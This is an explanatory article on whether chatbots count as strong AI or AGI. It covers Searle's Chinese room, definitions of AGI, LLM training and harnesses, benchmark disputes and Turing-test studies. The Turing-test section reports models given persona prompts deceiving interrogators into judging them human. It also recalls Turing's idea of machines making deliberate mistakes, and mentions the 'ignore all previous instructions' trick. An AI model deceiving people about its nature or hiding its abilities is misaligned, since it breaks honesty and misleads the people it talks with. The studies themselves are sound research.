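# Whether general-purpose chatbots count as strong or general artificial intelligence

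## What "strong AI", "general AI" and "chatbot" mean

A chatbot is a computer program that people converse with in ordinary language. Today's widely used chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. These chatbots answer questions, write prose and software, search the web, operate other programs and prove theorems. Since 2023, researchers and companies have argued over whether this range of abilities makes them artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with broad abilities at about human level. Many people use an older term, "strong AI", to mean the same thing.

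Experts disagree about whether the same systems count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) quotes the remark and notes that Brockman gave no definition or test. In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already declared AGI in 2023, based on far weaker models. The disagreement is partly about what Astra can do, but a good deal of it is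 about what "AGI" means.

### Strong AI: a thesis about minds

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to distinguish it from "weak AI". Weak AI is the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, because a program lets researchers state a hypothesis precisely and test it. Searle had no objection to this view. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, that it literally understands, and that its program also explains how people understand. Searle rejected strong AI, arguing that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

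In this sense, strong AI has very little to do with how capable a machine is. Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants, such as whether a man who stormed out after getting a burnt hamburger had eaten it. If that program had understood its stories, it would have had a mind in the relevant sense, though it could do almost nothing else. On Searle's view, a program might also understand no Chinese even if nobody could tell its Chinese answers from a native speaker's. A higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) therefore doesn't help establish whether a program is strong AI.

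People soon began to use the phrase "strong AI" more loosely. By the early 2000s, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was applying it to machines with broad, human-level abilities and contrasting it with "narrow AI". People still use the phrase both ways, so someone who calls chatbots strong AI may mean that they are very capable or that they have minds.

### AGI: a name for a research goal

Two groups coined the term "artificial general intelligence" independently. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies could set off arms races. Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can take the place of human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle.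 Gubrud specified that such systems need not be conscious, which distinguishes the term from Searle's "strong AI".

The people who made the term popular did not know of that paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recounts that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors had also considered "strong AI" but saw two problems with it. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of systems like Deep Blue, which played very strong chess, and philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007.

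The new name was partly a criticism of the rest of the field. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that it appealed to computer scientists who thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, heard it as a pejorative aimed at everyone else. "General" began as the opposite of "narrow", with no set threshold for counting as general, and Goertzel conceded that no real system would ever be totally general.

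Since then, some uses of "AGI" have become narrower and others more demanding. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. But robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. They came to cover only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

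Gubrud's paper already gave a reason why human level and superhuman level tend to blur. A machine that reproduced human intelligence would not tire, would have direct access to fast processors and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling, so reaching the human level would probably mean passing it. Of the two shifts, leaving out physical work makes it easier for a chatbot to qualify, because it removes the tasks a chatbot is most obviously unable to do, while a superhuman bar makes it harder, because it excludes a system that does everything about as well as an ordinary person.

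### What a verdict of "general" can rest on

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, and level is how well it does them. The two are independent, as two examples from Musser show. A pocket calculator outdoes every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so it is superhuman and narrow. The first LLMs could attempt a summary, a poem or a piece of code but were barely articulate, so they were general but performed poorly. Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI came with language is based on breadth. Someone who reserves the term for systems that match skilled professionals will reject that view even if they accept the same facts about the models.

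A system's level is hard to state because it needs a comparison group. OpenAI has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, asked in response which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. A single system's level also varies from task to task, which researchers call a jagged profile. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that general-purpose models could excel in complex contexts and still fail at counting objects, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

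Reliability also matters. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the chance of at least one success in several attempts from the chance that every attempt succeeds. If a system completes a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, then over three attempts it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and every time with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. The 98% is the relevant figure for a mathematician who needs one correct proof, while a company whose system deals with customers all day has to consider the 42%.

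Other definitions emphasize learning. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the capacity to learn any skill that a human can, just as efficiently. By that standard, a chatbot's knowledge of law, medicine and programming mainly shows what its training contained. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness similarly holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet first.

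Autonomy is how far a system carries out a task without human direction or correction. Two systems may produce the same report, but one is less autonomous if it needed a person to catch its mistakes along the way. Economic value is another criterion, and OpenAI's charter combines it with autonomy by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Johnson objects that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A machine could then become AGI, or stop being AGI, only because the labour market had changed.

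### How a chatbot works

Building a chatbot begins with training a neural network to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers feed it an enormous quantity of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training reduces the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token.

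Continuing a text well takes more than grammar. To continue "The capital of Australia is", a network needs some knowledge of geography, and to continue a proof it needs some mathematics. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete" because a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that some people who lose their speech to brain damage can still play chess or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning in LLMs.

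After this stage, a network continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of an answer. In instruction training, developers therefore show it requests paired with good replies. People or other models also compare alternative replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on problems. The model makes many attempts at tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Training then strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts, without anyone having to supply the method. The International AI Safety Report found that improvements were coming increasingly from "post-training", meaning the stages after text prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise credits the model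 to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is training meant to make a model behave as people intend. The common remark that chatbots "only predict the next word" accurately describes the first stage of training and the form of the output, which still appears one token at a time, but it leaves out what the later stages reward.

Once the model is in use, its parameters ordinarily stay fixed. It can use only as much of the current conversation as fits in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. Before replying, current models write out their reasoning in text that the user mostly does not see. If a task calls for a tool, the model writes a request in a set format. The surrounding software runs the search or the code and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there.

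A long job eventually fills the model's context window. Some software then discards the oldest text. OpenAI's products summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls compaction. Software can also store notes and feed them back in later sessions, and Anthropic has a process named "dreaming" that organises Claude's stored memories and corrects mistakes in them. Whether this counts as learning is debatable, because the notes can change what the system does in later sessions without changing the network.

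### Model, harness, chatbot and agent

People use a name like "ChatGPT" loosely for several different things. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that the boundary between models and systems was unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the network), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. The difference has had legal consequences. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, the product, over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model it ran on. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may have remained embedded in the model.

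A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing until the task is done. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a harness that works as an agent together with a Claude model. A chatbot is a product that people talk to. Since chatbots now usually come with web search, code execution and control of a computer, the same product can both answer questions and work as an agent. The strongest publicly available models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

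A test result can belong to any of these layers, and scores can differ greatly between them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. On its public games, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves as the record grew. The same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction. On a separate, partly private set of games, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning.

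News coverage then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) acknowledges that the outlet did this too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. Developers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes teams that see an agent's benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why.

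Both of Astra's scores measure the model together with the software that connects it to the game, because the model cannot play until some software shows it the board and passes on its moves. OpenAI prefers settings that match its products, which better indicate what a customer gets. ARC Prize keeps the minimal harness to allow a fair comparison between companies, and because it believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions.

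One model's results can also be credited to another. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. A list of everything "AI" has achieved may therefore not describe any single system that people can use.

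## The Turing test and conversation that passes for human

In a Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and guesses which is which. The machine passes if people cannot reliably tell. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, long before the terms "strong AI" and "AGI" were coined. Since 2025, several language models have passed it, but only when instructed to act like a particular kind of person.

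### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and sends them written questions to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he replaced the woman with a man. That is closer to today's version, in which a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

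This question was a substitute for "Can machines think?", which Turing considered too meaningless to deserve discussion. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, and he found that absurd. The game also avoids penalizing a machine for its looks or voice, and it lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about 30 seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing didn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

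The criterion in Turing's imitation game is whether the interrogator errs as often with the machine as with two people. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this forecast is separate from the criterion, though many people have since treated 70% as the pass mark.

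Much of the paper answers nine objections. Some of the replies are playful, and Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him smiling and giggling as he read passages aloud (Copeland, 2004, *The Essential Turing*). One objection was that only immortal souls think, and Turing replied that God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. He thought people who found thinking machines too dreadful to contemplate needed consolation more than refutation. Others cited Gödel's theorem, which implies that any given machine must fail on some questions, and he answered that nobody had proved humans free of similar limits. Three more objections were that the nervous system is not digital, that no set of rules covers all human conduct, and that humans might have telepathy. Turing took the telepathy objection seriously enough to suggest a telepathy-proof room.

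The other three objections still come up in arguments about chatbots. Ada Lovelace wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, and that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Another objection listed things machines would never do, such as have a sense of humour or learn from experience. Turing thought such lists mostly reflected how limited existing machines were. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that other people think either. He suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student to find out whether they understand a subject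 or have learnt it "parrot fashion".

Turing also accepted that the game might be unfair to machines, since a machine could think in a very unhuman way and fail. He considered this objection strong but thought it would not matter if a machine passed. On his account, passing is evidence of thinking, but a machine that fails may still think.

### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Early programs showed that people can mistake a very simple machine for a person. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, looked for keywords in the user's message and put parts of the message into a template. If someone wrote "I am unhappy at work", a rule for "I am" could produce "How long have you been unhappy at work?" When nothing matched, the program gave a stock reply such as "Please go on." Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role in which it seems natural to answer every question with another. Users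 credited the program with human qualities, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum objected when people treated it as a candidate for Turing's test.

From 1991 to 2019, an annual contest called the Loebner Prize tested chatbots on human judges. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria note in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) that the entrants relied largely on scripted replies, and that critics accused the contest of rewarding gimmicks. Eugene Goostman, a program from those years, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. At a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London, it convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, and the organisers announced that it had passed, using Turing's forecast as the threshold. The persona gave judges a reason to excuse bad grammar, missing knowledge and changes of subject, much as the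 psychotherapist script had done for ELIZA.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the first three-party Turing test that language models passed. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants from the research platform Prolific. They released the results in March 2025 and later added a replication with longer conversations.

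Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators questioned a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human and gave a reason. The analysis covered 1,023 games, and the median conversation had eight messages.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Every language model received a basic prompt telling it to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

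| System | Students, 5 min | Online participants, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online participants, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

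Interrogators always chose between one machine and one person, so the rates at which the two were judged human add up to 100%. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%. GPT-4.5's 73% means that interrogators picked the real person only 27% of the time. They detected a real difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Rahimov and colleagues argue that results like this point to a badly run experiment, because a perfect imitation could do no better than 50%. Jones and Bergen explain the result by saying that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and that many real people fit that idea poorly. On this view, the 73% is very good evidence that GPT-4.5 can deceive people, but it is not evidence that the model talks just as people do.

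The experiment included ELIZA because a rate near 50% could also come from judges who weren't trying. Interrogators identified the real person in 77% of ELIZA's games, so they could usually recognise a weak machine. Some who mistook ELIZA for the person said it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. GPT-4.5 met Turing's looser forecast even without a persona, since interrogators were right in 64% of those games, although the students were right in 72%.

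Few interrogators asked the kinds of questions that Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. They mostly cited writing style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. Verdicts were more accurate than most when interrogators judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something they thought any AI would know.

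### Longer conversations and better judges

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and conversations fixed at 15 minutes. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. LLaMa passed again, as did GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5. Interrogators spotted ELIZA more easily than before.

In a Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in a language with much less training text. They had predicted that the model would fail. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so small a sample, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, so the conversations were not really long. Many judges took colloquial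 Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but they were right in only two of the 23 assessments that relied on it.

Other experiments have had the opposite result. Rahimov and colleagues compared a two-minute chat with a single partner against a five-minute, three-party test that paid both humans a bonus if the judge was right. In the shorter test, 44% of judges caught Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model given a human persona, and in the longer one 71% did. Each group had only 29 to 41 judges, and the tests differed in several ways at once, so it's hard to know what helped. They also cite a three-party test with no time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. Jones and Bergen offered no bonus for correct verdicts, and they list incentives, practice with feedback and expert interrogators as things still to try.

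So far there is little evidence that expertise helps people tell humans from machines in live conversation. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Expertise in the subject may matter more. Segersven and Henttonen report that in an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Knowing the person may help too. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their team from ten years of messages, and friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to rule out luck. Speech seems harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time.

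Software can find differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other programs could pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, in 89%. The persona prompt was almost as effective against Claude as against people, cutting its accuracy from 96% to 59%, but GPTZero's accuracy held steady. The people who questioned the models that passed therefore could not tell them from humans, but the models' text still had clear statistical signs of being machine-written.

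### Telling AI writing from human writing

Software is also better than people at telling AI-written answers from human ones. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers to questions about stories involving irony or deception. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. People told the answers apart better than chance with both models, but clearly less well with GPT-5. GPT-5 was much better than people at telling its own answers from human ones. Even a simple statistical model, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93% accuracy.

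Most readers are close to chance at telling AI-written text from human writing, for most kinds of text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, who identified AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52% of the time. With poems, readers were right only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. People who use language models for writing every day, however, identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Professional knowledge of the subject seems to help less than this experience. In studies collected by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from experts' advice, and university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages.

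When readers judged quality rather than guessing the author in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), ordinary readers preferred AI writing throughout, while experts' preferences depended on how the models had been prepared. In the study, 28 writers from graduate writing programmes and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges, who did not know which text was which, preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked only from a prompt, but preferred the AI version in 62% after the models were further trained on an author's complete works. In a related set of 10,920 judgments, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that ordinary readers barely agreed with one another about quality, while trained readers agreed moderately.

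### From passing the test to intelligence

Needing a persona prompt to pass is a reason to doubt that a pass shows intelligence. With its ordinary settings, a chatbot would fail by saying that it is an AI, and GPT-4.5 did not do statistically better than ELIZA when it had only the basic prompt. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may not be able to work out how to do so. He and Jones still count the result as a pass, because every program needs instructions and further training could build the same behaviour into a model. The Finnish experiment also weakens the objection, because the researchers described the test to the model and asked it to write the prompt itself. The prompt called for short answers, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and the researchers added only a rule about length.

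Another objection is that the models win by imitating human weakness. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote itself a prompt whose stated aim is to seem like a credible ordinary person, not an intelligent one. Today's chatbots can prove theorems, but they would do better to hide that ability in this test. Turing had foreseen deliberate mistakes, but he imagined them as a disguise for a machine that could also discuss chess and poetry under questioning. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone cannot produce a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That is a good reply if the question is whether the models are skilled at social conversation, but it does less to show that they can reason, since so few interrogators tested reasoning. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

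The conversations are also short. Fifteen minutes is enough to show that a model can keep track of a conversation, answer unexpected remarks and maintain a character, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar skill, finish a week's work or recover from a mistake made days earlier. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that even the four scholars who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI has arrived treat this kind of conversation as the lowest of three tiers of evidence.

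The philosopher Ned Block made a more basic objection in 1981. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed length of time. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends its next line. It would pass any test of that length, but only by looking up its replies, and all the intelligence in them would have come from the programmers. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its behaviour, so no test of behaviour alone can prove that a machine is intelligent.

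The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build his lookup table. In the 15-minute games, an interrogator sent about 11 messages to each witness. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to say at each point, the table would have to cover 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, different conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, so it cannot be storing them all and must construct replies to conversations that nobody wrote down. Block could accept this, because his argument only needs the table to be possible in principle. The argument succeeds against the claim that intelligence is *nothing more than* the right behaviour. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss an actual chatbot's performance, since the chatbot must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Searle's Chinese room argument concerns whether that something could ever amount to understanding.

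## The Chinese room and whether a chatbot understands

The Chinese room is a 1980 thought experiment meant to show that a computer cannot understand language merely by running a program. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he uses the rulebook to work out which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, he is receiving a story and questions about it, and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that he understands nothing of the story, and that a computer running the same program doesn't either, because it does nothing he hasn't done.

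Searle was writing about Schank's story program, but he said his argument didn't depend on the program's details, so it also covers today's chatbots. An LLM produces each token through multiplications and additions that a person could in principle do by hand. Producing a single token of LLaMa-3.1-405B this way would take more than 25,000 years, at roughly two operations per parameter and one operation per second.

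### The argument and the replies to it

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. According to strong AI, some program makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could run that program by hand, whatever it is, by matching characters by shape.
3. That person would still understand no Chinese.
4. If the person running the program does not understand Chinese, then running it has not produced any understanding of Chinese.
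5. Therefore no program is enough to produce understanding, and strong AI is false.

Searle also argued more abstractly that a program has only syntax, or rules about the shapes of symbols, while a mind has semantics, because its thoughts are about something. He held that syntax alone is not enough for semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also describes a broader conclusion, that human minds are not computer-like information processors.

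Defenders of the *systems reply* reject step 4. They accept that the man understands no Chinese, but say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands it. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that his head would now contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that the only reason to credit the second subsystem with understanding is its behaviour, and the dispute is about whether behaviour is enough.

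Searle's answer assumes, without defending it, that if anything inside the man's head understood Chinese, the man would too. But people's brains work out distances from the small differences between what the two eyes see, and most people could not explain the geometry. So the man's failure to understand Chinese does not prove that nothing in him understands it, though the systems reply has not shown that anything does.

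According to the *robot reply*, step 5 holds for a program on its own, but a program controlling a robot with a camera and limbs would understand. Searle points out that this already gives up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on connections to the world as well as on a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he knows none of this and is still just matching shapes. Searle is again looking for understanding in the man and not in the whole robot, so his answer is only as strong as step 4. The same answer would apply equally to a chatbot that processes images and operates a computer.

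The *brain-simulator reply* imagines a program that copies every nerve impulse in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Its defenders reject step 4 for this program, asking how the speaker's own brain could produce understanding if the simulation did not. Searle responds by having the man operate a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, yet neither the man nor the pipes seem to understand Chinese. Searle argues that the simulation copies the pattern of nerve firings but not the brain's physical power to produce thought, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. The comparison is not decisive, because some simulations do produce the real thing. For example, a computer that simulates a pocket calculator gives real sums. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

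Searle believed that some machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines. He left it as an empirical question whether a machine made of other materials could also have the powers that let brains think. But he never identified those powers, so his account gives no way to check whether a given machine has them.

### Why no test score could satisfy Searle

Searle's argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so a chatbot that passes the Turing test, or gets full marks on any other test of behaviour, only does what he already assumed. He even agreed that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a human and they knew nothing else about it. But he thought they would have to withdraw that judgement once they learned that a program produced the behaviour, and everyone already knows that a program produces a chatbot's answers.

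A common objection is the one Turing made to Jefferson, that the same doubts would apply to other people. Searle replies that he is asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it. No experiment can then refute his argument, but he must accept that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one of them understood. Many researchers instead use "understanding" to mean the ability to explain something, apply it to new cases and notice when a statement about it is wrong. This kind of understanding comes in degrees and tests can measure it, whereas Searle put the computer's understanding at zero.

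Whether a chatbot is conscious is a separate question from whether it understands. Being conscious means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A newborn baby can probably feel pain before it understands any words, and a machine might understand a contract, in the practical sense, without feeling anything. A chatbot's statement that it is or isn't conscious is weak evidence, because its training shaped how it talks about itself. None of the experiments described below tests for consciousness.

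### The octopus and learning from text alone

Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University made a newer argument specifically about language models. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces it to a blog post and a 2018 dispute on Twitter. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place.

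The octopus can manage small talk. When the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with the kind of praise that usually followed such messages. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to turn some sticks into a weapon, the octopus has no useful reply because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only to predict text is given only the language, so they conclude that it cannot learn the other side of the relation. Their argument applies only to systems trained this way, whereas Searle's applies to all programs.

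Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't refute the argument by itself, since they have read a great deal about bears and the octopus had read only two people's messages. The strongest reply is that text contains more information about the world than the story suggests. People write about a world they share, so the patterns in their writing depend on how that world works, and a system that can predict text about new situations has to capture some of this. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) adds that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. Most people have learned about electrons and Napoleon in roughly this way. Bender and Koller can answer that people connect such words to others, like "small" or "man", that they know from experience, while the octopus knows no words from experience.

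The argument also applies only partly to current chatbots, because it covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn meaning if its text came with other information about what the text refers to. Many chatbots now also learn from images, and reinforcement learning rewards them for writing programs that run correctly. A model trained this way has at least some evidence of what an instruction like "sort this list" does.

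### What researchers find inside the networks

Experiments can partly answer whether learning to predict text can produce a model of what the text describes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) studied this question using Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small network of the same type as an LLM on millions of lists of legal moves. The training data did not include the board or the rules, and represented each square as an arbitrary symbol. The network learned to propose legal moves almost without error.

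The researchers then trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was right about 98% of the time, and much less often when they applied it to an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so they also altered the internal activity to make one square appear to hold the opposite colour. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position. The network had therefore built a representation of the board from lists of moves and was using it to produce legal moves.

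This is good evidence against the claim that training on symbols can teach only surface patterns. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, while no text fully describes the world. Networks can also perform well with an inaccurate internal model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, but their answers implied a map with streets that don't exist, and some networks often failed when forced to take detours.

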